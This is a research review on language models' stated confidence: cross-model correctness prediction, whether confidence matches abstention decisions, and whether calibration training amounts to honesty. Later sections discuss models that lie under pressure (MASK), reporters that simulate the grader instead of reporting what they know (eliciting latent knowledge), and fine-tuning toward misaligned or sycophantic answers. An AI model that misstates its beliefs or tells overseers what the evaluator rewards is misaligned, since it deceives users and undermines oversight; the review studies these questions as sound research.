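*Generalized Correctness Models* (Xiao, Patil and colleagues, 2026) applied the comparison to correctness. Xiao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama3-70B to predict, from an MMLU question alone, whether it would answer correctly, and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-72B to predict the same thing about Llama. Llama's predictions were right 77.6% of the time and Qwen's 78.2%. When the predictors also saw Llama's answer, Qwen predicted better than Llama. Qwen also predicted better on its own answers. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to Qwen's greater knowledge of the subjects, since it answered 83.5% of MMLU questions correctly, compared with 78.3% for Llama.

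The tie in the first comparison is weak evidence that privileged access is absent. Llama gets about 78% of MMLU questions right, so always predicting "correct" would score about 78%, the same as both trained models. The two models could tie at this level because neither has learned much, and accuracy would barely reflect a modest difference in how well they rank the questions.

Other experiments in the paper provide stronger evidence. Xiao and colleagues trained a Qwen3-8B model on the graded answers of eight models, including Qwen3-8B itself, and call the result a generalized correctness model. It predicted Qwen3-8B's correctness with an AUROC of 0.867, compared with 0.835 for a Qwen3-8B trained only on its own answers. For Phi-3-mini, which was not in its training data, its AUROC was 0.876, compared with 0.853 for a predictor trained on Phi-3-mini's answers.

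The generalized model was trained on eight times as many graded answers as each specialised one, so its lead may partly reflect the extra data. All of these predictors were also given the answer they were judging, and much of their skill must come from assessing whether it was true. Still, if a model's own record held important information that other models' records lacked, the model trained on Phi-3-mini's answers should have had an advantage in predicting whether Phi-3-mini was correct.

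Removing the answering model's name lowered the generalized model's accuracy only moderately, from 78.9% to 76.3%, in a version where the predictor saw the question and the chosen option but not the full response. This was still above the specialized model's 74.5%. Most of what the generalized model had learned was about questions and answers in general.

This skill carried over to other models more easily than to other questions. After training on MMLU, the generalized model ranked answers to TriviaQA questions as well as a predictor trained on TriviaQA (AUROC 0.896 and 0.895), but its confidence was less well calibrated (ECE 0.105 compared with 0.023). Rescaling its confidence with 5% of the TriviaQA data reduced the ECE to 0.031. The trivia probe likewise could still rank answers on MATH-500, though its confidence was poorly calibrated there.

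### Questions where the models disagree

Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) argue in *Masked by Consensus* that comparisons of this kind can hide privileged access because models tend to fail on the same questions. Suppose models A and B are both right or both wrong on 80 of 100 questions. A probe that predicted B's correctness perfectly from B's hidden states would also predict A's correctness 80% of the time, without any information about A.

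The study used Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B without fine-tuning them. For each model, it fitted probes to predict whether the model would answer a question correctly. One probe used the model's own hidden states at the end of the question, and others used the states of the other two models or those of an embedding model, which turns text into vectors. Three of the datasets tested factual recall and two tested mathematics.

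On the full test sets, their results agreed with those of Xiao and colleagues. The outside probes did as well as the model's own probe on mathematical questions, and on factual questions for two of the three models. The models also had the same result, right or wrong, on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematical ones, which is as often as the argument requires.

Ashuach and colleagues then scored the same probes only on questions where one model was right and the other wrong. The probe on the model's own states now did better on factual questions in all nine combinations of model and dataset, but it still had no advantage in mathematics. The factual advantage was absent in the early layers, appeared about a quarter to two fifths of the way through the network, and then grew. This is roughly where the advantage would be expected to appear if it came from whether each model succeeded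 in retrieving the fact.

They put the factual advantage at about 5%. This is the share of the remaining distance to a perfect score that the model's own probe covers:

share = (own AUROC − best outside AUROC) / (1 − best outside AUROC)

The differences in AUROC are smaller. When the comparison also included the larger Qwen3-32B as an outside predictor, they ranged from 0.015 to 0.034 for the three models. The reported shares imply that, averaged over layers, the models' own probes had AUROCs of about 0.50 to 0.57 on these questions, and the best outside probes about 0.48 to 0.56. So even a model's own states were poor predictors on the questions where it differed from its peers. At the best layer the differences reached 0.081, but the AUROCs of the models' own probes were still below 0.60.

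Restricting the test to disagreements also puts the outside probe at a disadvantage. In the example of A and B, a probe that perfectly predicts when B is right would be wrong about A on all 20 remaining questions. Part of the measured gap may therefore come from B's state leading to wrong predictions about A, and only part from useful information in A's state. On TriviaQA, for example, Llama's own probe had an AUROC of about 0.50, no better than guessing, and led only because the best outside probe did slightly worse. Ashuach and colleagues answer a related objection, that disagreements are just harder questions, by pointing out that harder questions should hurt both probes equally, but this doesn't remove the outside probe's disadvantage.

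Despite the handicap, the gap shows that B's hidden states contain information about B's own success beyond what anyone could learn from the question. Without that information, the outside probe could not be misled in this way. The size of the gap, however, is a poor guide to how much a model would gain from using the information.

Much of the shared signal is familiarity with the topic. Ashuach and colleagues reduced each question to its names and nouns and fitted new probes to the model's states for the reduced text. The new probes recovered between 54% and 75% of the original probes' above-chance performance on the factual datasets, and 76% on MATH. They recovered none of it on GSM1K, a set of school mathematics problems, because you can't tell from words like "savings account" how hard the calculation is.

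### Can the findings be reconciled?

The two sets of results conflict less than their titles suggest. Xiao et al. and Ashuach et al. both find little or no benefit from using the model's own states on ordinary test sets. Whether a model answers correctly can be predicted mostly from how hard the question is for models in general, which any capable model can learn. Any privileged access shows up as a faint signal on the smaller number of factual questions where similar models differ. Xiao et al. did not analyze those questions separately, so their results can't rule it out.

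The split between facts and mathematics also makes sense. Whether a model recalls a particular name depends on accidents of its training that another model doesn't share. The fictional facts are an extreme case, since only the fine-tuned model was trained on them. The difficulty of a calculation, by contrast, is mostly visible in the problem, so the good ranking on MATH-500 may not require privileged access.

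It is less clear whether the results of Yax and colleagues depend on a model's access to its own state. They call the reading of concentration first-person because the model could take it from that state. If the evidence on shared difficulty is a guide, though, another model could probably predict much of that concentration from the question. A direct test would train a second model to predict the first one's concentration and compare its predictions with the first model's own on distant subjects, especially on factual questions that only one of them answers firmly.

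An outside predictor may be better than the model itself at detecting errors the model makes consistently. The concentration of the model's answers can't expose these errors, but a second model that would answer correctly can. Tan and colleagues found that adding Qwen's hidden states improved the detection of Llama's consistent errors, and Li and colleagues found that their trained Llama judged GPT-4o's answers better than GPT-4o did. Even if a model limited to its own internal state reported it perfectly, an outside predictor might still judge its answers more accurately.

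None of these studies ran the cross-model test on a model trained to write its confidence. Yax and colleagues used a readout, Ashuach and colleagues used probes on unchanged models, and Xiao and colleagues used the probability of the word "yes". The test would be fairly simple with Probe-SD. Researchers would train a second model on the same 10,000 responses and probe scores as the Qwen student, then have both models state their confidence in the student's answers to new factual questions. If the student judged its answers better than the second model did on questions where their knowledge differs, its training would have taught it to use information specific to itself. If the second model judged them equally well even on those questions, the student's confidence could be explained by what any model can learn about Qwen's mistakes from the training data.

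## Whether the stated number agrees with what the model does

If someone claims to be 90% sure of an answer but won't take an even bet on it, we have reason to doubt the 90%. Researchers can check a language model in a similar way, without looking at its hidden states. If the stated confidence is a sincere report, it should fit the model's other statements and its choices, such as whether it submits or withholds an answer.

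### Submitting or withholding an answer

Kumaran (2026) ran this check on eight models that had no confidence training, in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*. Each model answered a question and then, in a separate call, stated its confidence in that answer. In a third call, it received the question and its answer again, but not the stated confidence, and chose between showing the answer to a fictitious user and replying "I don't know". The earlier calls did not mention this choice.

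Kumaran then measured how well stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones, and submitted answers from withheld ones. The AUROC was higher for submitted versus withheld answers, by 0.16 on average. For the probability of the answer token, the two AUROCs were about equal. In the four models that answered without reasoning, stated confidence was a poor guide to correctness, with AUROCs between 0.51 and 0.68, compared with 0.62 to 0.80 for the token probability.

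Such a gap can arise even if the stated confidence contains only information about correctness. For example, a model might again give ten answers, five at 80% confidence (four of them right) and five at 40% (two right). These numbers are perfectly calibrated, and their AUROC for correctness is 0.71. If the model withholds every answer below 60%, the same numbers predict its decisions perfectly, with an AUROC of 1. The gap of 0.29 exists only because the decision depends directly on the number, while correctness also depends on luck.

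### The residual analysis

Kumaran looked for something besides correctness in the stated confidence by removing the part that the token probability could explain. For each non-reasoning model and question set, Kumaran fitted a straight line that predicted the stated confidence from the token probability. The residual is the stated confidence minus the line's prediction, so if the line predicts 70% and the stated confidence is 85%, the residual is +15 points. Kumaran used the token probability as a proxy for the model's evidence because it was the best available predictor of correctness. Kumaran also did the reverse, removing from the token probability the part that the stated confidence could explain.

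| Signal (median over eight combinations of model and question set) | AUROC for the decision | AUROC for correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, without the part explained by token probability | 0.64 | 0.49 |
| Token probability, without the part explained by stated confidence | 0.63 | 0.69 |

When a model stated more confidence than its token probability would predict, it was more likely to submit the answer, but the answer was no more likely to be right. The pattern held when Kumaran also controlled for question difficulty and whether the answer was correct. The extra confidence therefore doesn't reflect evidence about the answer that the token probability left out.

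Kumaran concludes that stated confidence partly reflects the model's readiness to commit to an answer. Another explanation is that the model makes a noisy estimate of correctness and withholds the answer if the estimate is too low. According to the paper, the residual would then be pure noise and would predict neither submission nor correctness. But the residual could still predict submission if the model uses the same noisy estimate to decide whether to submit. Suppose the evidence supports 60% confidence, the model withholds answers below 65%, and an error adds 10 points to its estimate. The model then states 70% and submits the answer. Over many answers, such errors would predict submission but not correctness, as in the table. The same error can easily occur in two separate calls because the model sees the same question and answer in both.

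The analysis shows that the stated number and the model's decision share something unrelated to correctness, but it can't distinguish a separate readiness to commit from an ordinary error that affects both. Either way, these models' stated numbers predict what they will do better than whether they are right. Xi and colleagues cite the finding as a reason to derive the stated number from a new source instead of rescaling it.

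The gap was about as large in the four reasoning models, appearing in 15 of 16 combinations of model and question set. The residual analysis is less informative for these models because the token probability was a poor stand-in for the evidence. It predicted correctness worse than the stated confidence did in four of the seven combinations where Kumaran could measure it. Both later calls also included the reasoning text, and any doubts in it could have both lowered the confidence and discouraged submission.

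Hidden states from Gemma 4 31B support the same conclusion. A probe on the state just after the answer, before the model had seen any mention of withholding, reached an AUROC of 0.94 in predicting whether the model would later withhold the answer. A probe for correctness reached only 0.66. Some difference is expected, because the decision is the model's own output and correctness depends on facts outside it.

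### The signal behind the decision

A correlation between confidence and decisions doesn't show that confidence affects the decisions. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, tested this by steering Gemma 3 27B on multiple-choice questions that had "abstain" as a fifth option. They manipulated confidence as measured by the model's token probabilities, not its stated number. Their steering vector was the difference between the model's average hidden states on 25 questions where the best answer option was far more probable than abstaining and on 25 where the margin was small.

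Steering varied the abstention rate from 66.5% to 7.0%, compared with 28.2% without steering. Kumaran and colleagues attribute about two thirds of the effect to a shift of probability from abstaining to the answer options. But the margin that defined the vector already included the probability of abstaining, so the vector probably contains some preference for or against abstaining regardless of confidence. The experiment is therefore good evidence that an internal direction controls abstention, but weaker evidence that this direction represents confidence in the answer.

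That study used stated confidence only as a predictor of abstention, and it helped predict abstention in all four models tested, even after accounting for the token probability. Kumaran later came closer to a causal test by steering Gemma 4 with a vector built from answers given high and low stated confidence, after removing the component it shared with token probability. Steering towards low confidence raised the abstention rate, while steering towards high confidence had a smaller effect, perhaps because the model already rarely abstained. Steering changes the internal state associated with the stated number, so the result doesn't show that writing a lower number makes a model abstain.

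*Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (2025) describes a game in which a model either answers a question itself or delegates it to a teammate. After controlling for surface features of the questions, most models' choices followed the entropy of their answer probabilities, a measure of uncertainty, more closely than their stated confidence did.

### When the stakes change

Agreement in ranking is a fairly weak requirement. A model can withhold its least confident answers first and still submit far too many. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, tested whether models move the cut-off when errors become more expensive. A right answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost λ points, and abstaining scored 0. Answering with a chance *c* of being right is worth c − (1 − c)λ on average, so it pays only if

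c ≥ λ / (1 + λ)

The cut-off is 50% with a penalty of 1, 91% with a penalty of 10, and 99% with a penalty of 100. The models, all released by the end of 2025, kept answering almost every question at every penalty, and their stated confidence hardly changed. The table gives results for four of the ten models on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, averaged over penalties of 10 or more.

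| Model | Mean stated confidence | Decisions that fit the stated confidence | Mean distance from the cut-off (0 if the decision fits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 51% | 19% | 37 points |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, thinking | 76% | 12% | 17 points |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89% | 40% | 8 points |
| Qwen3-Next, thinking | 94% | 49% | 3 points |

The last column matters because the share of fitting decisions counts a near miss the same as a large contradiction. Qwen3-Next often answered when its stated confidence was just below the cut-off. GPT-5-nano stated about 50% on average and answered when the cut-off was 91%. Each model would have scored higher by applying the cut-off to its own stated confidence, even though that confidence was far too high on these questions.

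Telling the models to use their confidence when deciding made almost no difference, which Wang and colleagues attributed to a strong tendency to answer. Models can follow a confidence threshold in some settings. When Kumaran and colleagues told GPT-4o to abstain below a threshold, it abstained more as the threshold rose. Gemma 3 27B barely responded to the same instruction, but it did respond to a paraphrase that Kumaran and colleagues picked from 20 candidates. A stated number may therefore reflect the model's uncertainty correctly even when the model's action doesn't match it. The model may have failed to turn a penalty into a rule for when to answer, or the mismatch may come from the wording of the prompt.

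### Training the decision and testing the number

If a stated confidence and a decision draw on the same internal signal, training one should improve the other. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Latent Metacognitive Capability in Language Models* (ICML 2026) tested this by fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B only on choices between answering a question and delegating it. The model's stated confidence also improved, even though the training labels contained no confidence numbers.

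"Improved" here means a closer match to how uncertain the model was between the answer options when it answered directly. The study did not compare the numbers with accuracy, so a model that stated 95% for a wrong answer it strongly favoured would have scored well. The transfer is therefore evidence about faithful confidence. It fits the study's explanation that training connects an existing uncertainty signal to both kinds of output, but it would also occur if the model had learned a new way to recognise hard questions and used it for both.

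Learning to express confidence in one format doesn't necessarily transfer to another. *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025) trained models either to state a confidence for one question or to say which of two questions they were more likely to answer correctly. Neither skill carried over to the other, although the second task requires only comparing two confidences. A model that had learned to use a general estimate of its own reliability should have managed both tasks after training on either. Training on both tasks together worked better.

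### The number in the reasoning and the number at the end

Xi and colleagues compared the confidence in the reasoning with the final one for the original Qwen3-14B as well as for the two trained models:

| Model | Responses with a confidence in the reasoning | Differing by more than 20 points |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 7,818 | 0.5% |
| ConfTuner | 8,126 | 28.0% |
| Probe-SD | 8,949 | 0.1% |

The final confidence number from a model trained with ConfTuner is far better calibrated than the original model's, but in more than a quarter of these responses it contradicts what the model has just written. This makes it harder to treat the number as a report of the model's view.

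Probe-SD's near-perfect agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because its training data was edited so that any confidence stated in the reasoning matched the final number. The student may have learned just to copy the earlier number. Agreement also doesn't guarantee accurate confidence, since the original model's two numbers agreed almost as reliably (0.5%) while both were badly overconfident.

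A stricter check would be to change the number in the student's reasoning and let the student continue from there. If the final number always matched the edited one, the student would just be copying it. If the final number returned to its original value, the student would be drawing on something other than its own text.

### Answers that cannot both be right

Glasgow and York can't both have been the first UK city of culture, so the confidences a model gives them should add up to at most 100%. They may add up to less, because some other city could be the answer. Damani and colleagues tested RLCR with conflicting answers and found that it made high confidence in contradictory answers less common. Xi and colleagues adapted the test to Probe-SD. They sampled 16 responses to each TriviaQA question, averaged the stated confidence for each distinct answer, and added up the averages.

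The sum averaged 2.29 for the original model and 1.38 for Probe-SD, though coherence allows at most 1. The share of questions with a sum above 2 fell from 33.3% to 13.3%.

This is better evidence than the agreement within a response, because Probe-SD's training set has only one response per question and so contains no comparisons between rival answers. Still, any method that lowers an overconfident model's numbers will lower their sum. Checking whether Probe-SD did more than that would require running the same test on the original model's numbers after isotonic regression, which Xi and colleagues don't report.

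The remaining excess may follow from what the probe measures. Suppose seven of ten sampled answers are Glasgow, which is correct, and three are York. A label that estimates accuracy on the question gives both cities 70%. These labels are perfectly calibrated, since 70% of the answers are right, but they are incoherent because they add up to 140%. Sample-agreement labels would add up to 100%, even if both cities were wrong. Because the probe only weakly separates answers to the same question, a student that learned the probe's scores faithfully would fail the coherence test much as one trained on accuracy would.

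When the student gave the same answer to a question several times, its confidence usually stayed fairly stable, but on 13.1% of questions the standard deviation was 20 points or more. Some of that variation could reflect real differences in the reasoning that led to the answer.

### What behaviour can establish

A contradiction is evidence that a stated confidence is insincere, but how strong that evidence is depends on the likely cause. ConfTuner's conflicting numbers are strong evidence because they appear in the same response and answer the same question. Answering despite a heavy penalty is weaker evidence because the model may have failed to work out what the penalty implies.

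Agreement is weaker evidence, because training can produce it directly. Probe-SD's edited examples trained the two numbers to agree. In ESMA, Park and colleagues trained self-report to agree with knowledge by rewarding the model whenever its "Yes" or "No" matched its performance. Agreement can also come from the text itself. In *Nudgeability* (2026), wording that expressed confidence or doubt changed how often reasoning models delegated a question, by a median of 20.6 percentage points across 18 experiments. Whether a model switched on a question had little to do with whether it could answer that question unaided. A model that reads its own "40%" and then delegates may therefore be reacting to the written number.

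Agreement between a model's stated confidence and its behavior is therefore most informative when the model wasn't trained to produce that agreement. For models trained on a probe's scores, the obvious test is Kumaran's, in which the model chooses whether to submit or withhold an answer and its stated number is kept out of the prompt. Xi and colleagues don't report such a test. Their student might state 30% where the original model stated 90% and still submit the same answers, because the training changed the number but not the decision. Its confidence would then be more accurate than before but agree less with what it does. If the student instead began to withhold the answers it now rates at 30%, without any training on withholding, the new number would be connected to its decisions. That connection could still come from a learned estimate of question difficulty that affects both.

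## Arguments over whether this training makes a model more honest

Researchers often describe better confidence statements as a gain in honesty. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) uses the term "honesty alignment" for calibrating a model's confidence. Whether the term fits depends on what honesty is and on whether a language model has beliefs that its stated confidence could report.

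### Honesty, truthfulness and calibration

*Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) calls an AI system truthful if what it states is true, honest if it believes what it states, and undeluded if what it believes is true. An honest and undeluded system must be truthful, but an honest system with false beliefs will state falsehoods. Sincerity is honesty in a single statement, so a speaker who answers "York" and believes it is sincere even though the right answer is Glasgow. *Truthful AI* lists calibration separately, in a broader set of desirable traits that includes clarity and openness about the limits of one's knowledge.

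| Property | What has to match |
|---|---|
| Truthfulness | Statements and the world |
| Honesty | Statements and the speaker's beliefs |
| Calibration | Stated confidence and the frequency of being right |
| Faithful confidence | Stated confidence and internal uncertainty |

If it rains on 30% of June days in a city, a weather service that forecasts a 30% chance of rain every day in June is perfectly calibrated. But on a morning when its forecasters see a storm coming and privately put the chance at 90%, the published 30% is insincere. Someone who claims to be 95% sure, means it, and is right 60% of the time is sincere but badly calibrated.

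If a model's stated confidence matches its internal uncertainty, and its internal uncertainty matches its accuracy, then its stated confidence is calibrated. Good calibration alone doesn't show that either match holds. Liu and colleagues train for faithful confidence because a model can look well calibrated and still misstate its internal uncertainty.

In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) score honesty and accuracy separately. They pair each checkable fact with a prompt that gives the model a reason to misstate it. They also ask about the fact three times without pressure, and add two indirect questions if the answer is yes or no. If the answers given without pressure agree, they count as the model's belief. Contradicting that belief under pressure counts as a lie, while a false belief counts only as an inaccuracy. Across 27 models, all from early 2025 or before, those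 trained with more compute tended to be more accurate (rank correlation 0.87) but less honest (−0.60). Ren and colleagues classify calibration research as work on truthfulness, because it doesn't usually test whether a model knowingly says something false.

### The view that the model now says what it knew

On one view, confidence training makes a model more honest because it teaches the model to report information it already had. Cacioli calls uninformative stated confidence a "readout failure", meaning that the signal exists in the hidden states but the process that writes the answer doesn't transmit it. Miao and Ungar also blame a failure to read out signals already present, and Sarfati and colleagues describe the stated probability as a distortion of a well-calibrated internal one. In the York example, training moves the stated 85% towards the 66.5% that the hidden state supported.

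Two results fit this view. ConfTuner succeeded with only 2,000 graded answers, which are too few to teach a model much about which facts it knows. A student model trained only on trivia also ranked mathematics solutions well.

Even so, the change would be a modest gain in honesty. *Representation Engineering* (2023) sorts untruthful outputs into capability failures and dishonesty, and the 85% for York fits neither category well. The model had the information, so this wasn't simply a capability failure. But lying, as Ren and colleagues define it, also requires intending to make someone accept the false statement. Nobody has shown that the model intended anyone to overrate York, so its overconfidence before training is closer to a verbal habit than to a lie.

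The weak step in this argument is inferring that a model knows something because its hidden states contain information about it. A blood sample can contain information about a disease that the patient knows nothing about. If a doctor teaches the patient to recite the risk shown by the test, the patient will give the right number but won't be revealing a belief they already held. A probe finds information in a hidden state much as a test finds it in blood. Further evidence is needed to show that the model itself was using that information.

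### The view that the model learned a number that scores well

The opposing view is that the trained number is just another learned output. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) argues that a stated confidence is only more text, and that a language model learns how people express confidence but not how often such claims are correct. Confidence training supplies those frequencies, but on this view the result is still text that fits the training data. *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) similarly argues that a model asked any question about its beliefs probably won't examine its own state to answer, because it only needs a reasonable reply that accords with its training.

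Paying a person according to the Brier score gives them a reason to report the probability they already have in mind. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) points out that this method doesn't carry over to language models, which can't receive the money and might not care about it. Training instead adjusts the weights until the model writes numbers with a low loss, whatever process produces them. The proofs behind RLCR and ConfTuner therefore establish which number scores best, but not that a model stating it is sincere.

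The confidence a model learns to state also depends heavily on the training labels. Xi and colleagues used the same procedure to train one Qwen student on the probe's scores and another on the original model's overconfident numbers. On the quarter of TriviaQA cases where the original model's number most exceeded the probe's score, the first student stayed within 16 points of the probe, while the second was off by 59.

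The model does not seem able to learn every mapping equally well. The student trained on accuracy labels failed to reproduce its near-zero labels closely, even on its own training questions. A confidence report can also be sincere even if the model learned to give it through training. Children learn to say "it hurts" partly through adults' corrections, and they then use those words to report real pain. The report's sincerity turns on whether the stated number depends on the model's own state, which the patching experiments and cross-model comparisons have tested only in part.

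### Reporting what one knows or predicting the grader

Christiano, Cotra and Xu analyse the same dispute as a training problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (2021). In their example, an AI system guards a diamond. One part of the system predicts what the security camera will show, and developers train another part, the reporter, to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. Humans supply the training answers for cases simple enough for them to judge.

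The reporter could learn to be a *direct translator*, which puts what the predictor has inferred into plain answers, or a *human simulator*, which gives the answers that a human watching the camera would give. Both give the same answers in training, so they have the same loss. They differ once a thief tampers with the camera in a way no human could detect. The direct translator then reports that the diamond is gone, and the human simulator reports that it is safe. If the training answers contain human mistakes, the simulator has the lower loss because it reproduces them.

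Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, extend this idea to any source of feedback, human or not, and call a model that predicts the feedback an *evaluation simulator*. They prove two results about idealised agents that always give the best answer for their training objective:

- If the evaluator makes mistakes during training that an agent can learn to predict, every such agent is an evaluation simulator.
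- If the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere, a training method with no preference among equally capable agents may still produce an evaluation simulator.

With accuracy labels, a grader marks each answer by comparing it with an answer key. A model could learn to state the chance that its answer is true or the chance that it will be marked correct, and these differ if, for example, the key is out of date. Suppose a model gives a city's current population but has learned that the key uses old figures. It would get a lower loss by stating low confidence, even with good evidence for its answer. If the key has few errors, the two probabilities rarely differ, and good calibration can't show which one the model has learned to state.

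With probe labels, the probe is the evaluator, and at least some of its mistakes are learnable. It gives high scores to many answers that the model gets consistently wrong, and so does the student. An ideal student would therefore simulate the probe. However, unlike a human watching a camera, the probe computes its score from the model's own hidden state. A student that does the same computation on its own hidden state is also translating that state into a number, so simulating the probe would be the same as reporting a belief, provided that the probe measures a belief. A student could instead predict the probe's score from the type of question, and the loss does not distinguish between these two students.

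The theorems don't show that real training produces simulators. The experiments with different labels suggest that, among equally good solutions, gradient descent tends to find ones the model can compute from its existing hidden states. Friedl and colleagues also prove that honest and true answers coincide for agents with enough capability and information, so rewarding truth can reward honesty. But confidence training matters most on questions where the model lacks that information.

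### Whether there is a belief to report

The two views above assume the model has some belief about its answer. According to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), honesty is "operationally undefined" where researchers have no insight into what a model assesses as true. The psychology of self-monitoring does not yet provide that insight. In *Metacognition in LLMs*, a survey of research on how models monitor their own thinking, Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026) found no clear definition of metacognition for language models.

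Levinstein and Herrmann showed that a probe can classify statements accurately without detecting what a model believes. They trained probes on the hidden states of LLaMA 30B, a 2023 model, for true and false statements about animals, companies and other subjects. The probes then classified 81% to 83% of statements about scientific facts correctly. But when the researchers negated such statements, as in "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", accuracy fell to between 37% and 41%, worse than guessing. Adding the original facts and some negated statements about companies to the training data raised this only to between 53% and 60%. The probes had apparently learned a feature that correlated with truth in their training statements but not in general.

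Question difficulty could play the same role in a confidence probe. It correlates with correctness in any set of graded answers, so a probe that detects only difficulty can still get a good AUROC.

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards for deciding whether a representation is enough like a belief, each of which it can meet to some degree. The Qwen3-14B probe of Xi and colleagues meets them unevenly:

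| Standard | Requirement | Evidence on the probe |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | It is right where the model should have true beliefs | AUROC of 0.948 on TriviaQA |
| Coherence | Reworded and related claims get probabilities that fit together | Scores move little when options change order (standard deviation 0.051 on MMLU), but the probe only weakly separates rival answers |
| Uniformity | The same readout works across subjects | The ranking carries over to mathematics, but the scale doesn't |
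| Use | The model relies on it when deciding what to write | Not established |

The probe's training is a further reason to doubt that it detects belief. Herrmann and Levinstein would check accuracy on facts the model should know, where its beliefs and the truth coincide. Xi and colleagues also fitted their probe to many wrong answers, and the loss penalises it for giving any of them a high score. A perfect belief detector would give a high score to a wrong answer the model firmly believes, so training on correctness pushes the probe away from belief in the cases where belief and truth differ.

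Evans and colleagues expect that a good way of ascribing beliefs to an AI system would predict its behaviour and correspond to the computations that cause that behaviour. The first criterion gives some reason to treat an untrained model's stated confidence as its belief, because in Kumaran's experiments stated confidence predicted whether a model would submit an answer better than it predicted whether the answer was right. Training the model to state a probe's score instead could make its statements more accurate but less representative of the state that guides its choices.

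### A firmly held error

Honest and calibrated confidence reports differ most when a model is highly confident in a wrong answer. On the multiple-choice questions that Qwen consistently got wrong, the original model's stated confidence averaged 89%, while the averages for the probe and for the students trained on either probe labels or accuracy labels were all between 65% and 69%.

If the probe measures what the model believes, the model was only fairly sure of these answers, and training made its stated confidence both more honest and more accurate. If a belief is whatever the model answers consistently, as in MASK, the model firmly believed these wrong answers, and 89% was the more honest report. On that definition, training improved the model's calibration but made it less honest.

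These results can't settle whether the two students were reporting an internal signal or had merely learned which number to state. Both stated roughly the confidence that a predictor would state if it could hardly tell these errors from correct answers. They could have learned to do this without any belief about their answers, but the results would look the same if they were reporting an internal signal that doesn't separate the errors from correct answers.

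A model that learned its accuracy labels perfectly would answer York with 0% confidence every time, which makes the conflict plainer because the model is in effect both asserting and denying the answer. A person who discovered they were always wrong about such things would stop believing the answer was York and probably stop saying it.

*Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* describes its two-stage method, EliCal, as honesty training. The first stage trains the model to state a confidence based on how well its sampled answers agree, and the second uses a small number of graded answers to adjust that confidence towards correctness. When the sampled answers are all the same wrong answer, the first stage pushes the stated confidence up and the second pushes it down, so at most one of them can be teaching the model to report honestly.

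### Labels from another checkpoint

Xi and colleagues argue that a suitable label must come from the model's own knowledge, unlike an external judge's rating. Their main students only partly meet this condition, because they start from the base version of each model and the probe read the reasoning version. The table compares them with students that started from the reasoning version and were trained on the same labels.

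| Student | ECE, TriviaQA | ECE, other sets | AUROC, other sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, from the base version | 0.024 | 0.113 | 0.783 |
| Qwen, from the reasoning version | 0.031 | 0.135 | 0.774 |
| Ministral, from the base version | 0.029 | 0.140 | 0.783 |
| Ministral, from the reasoning version | 0.064 | 0.142 | 0.778 |

If the training taught each student to report its own state, labels taken from that state should have had some advantage, but they had none on these measures. This favours the view that the student learns to map questions and answers to numbers that need not describe its own state. The evidence is fairly weak, though, because the reasoning version was built from the base version and the two probably share most of their knowledge. The base version may also have been easier to train for reasons unrelated to honesty, such as having no established tendency to state 95%.

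A better test would look separately at questions that one version answers more reliably than the other, because an average over all questions can't show what happened on these. Suppose the reasoning version was uncertain of an answer, so that the label is 66%, but the student produces the answer reliably. Stating 66% would mean the student is reporting the other model's state, while stating 95% despite the label would mean it has learned to report its own. Such questions probably exist, because the students that started from the base version were about two points more accurate on TriviaQA than the original Qwen model.

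Someone who doubts that the probe measures belief would not count either kind of student as more honest. If the probe mostly measures question difficulty, that would also explain why the starting point mattered so little, since a question that is hard for one version is usually hard for the other.

### Honesty under pressure

Confidence training could still make a model more honest in other situations, for example when a prompt gives it a reason to mislead. No published study seems to have tested this. Two related studies from 2026 tested the reverse effect by training a model to behave badly and then measuring its confidence.

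*Confidently Deceptive* (2026) fine-tuned a Qwen model on nearly 22,000 scenarios with the misaligned option as the target answer. The examples contained no confidence reports or instructions to deceive, so the study could test whether changing a model's preferences also affects how confidently it assesses and defends its answers. Its benchmarks included 334 items from MASK.

*Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) trained a model to agree with its users, even when they were wrong. Despite the title, two rounds of this training raised the model's expected calibration error by only 0.006, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.38). If agreeing with users and misstating confidence had a common cause, the training would probably have had a larger effect, but a single small result can't rule out a link.

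Training a model to state its confidence accurately may not make it much more honest in other ways. Most confidence training uses neutral questions, so the model never practises telling the truth when a falsehood would serve some other goal. Skill at stating confidence also failed to transfer to a similar task, saying which of two questions the model was more likely to get right. However, Llama's stated confidence improved after training only on choices between answering and delegating, so the effects of training can sometimes extend beyond the trained format.

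A direct test would be to run MASK on both the Probe-SD student and the student that had the same training without new confidence numbers. Researchers could also ask both models how confident they are in what they said under pressure. If the Probe-SD student contradicted its neutral answer with a false statement, low stated confidence would expose the lie, but a stated confidence of 90% would be part of it, even if the student's confidence was well calibrated on trivia.

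### What developers say they are aiming for

The developers of these training methods state different aims. *Direct Confidence Alignment* and Liu and colleagues both put matching a model's stated confidence to an internal signal ahead of matching it to the facts. Xi and colleagues say that better-calibrated confidence should support "honest communication of uncertainty", but they measure success against correct answers.

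AI companies have also used the word "honesty" loosely. Ren and colleagues quote a 2023 definition from Anthropic in which honesty evaluations test whether models are "providing accurate and factual information", and object that a model can do better on such a test just by having more knowledge.

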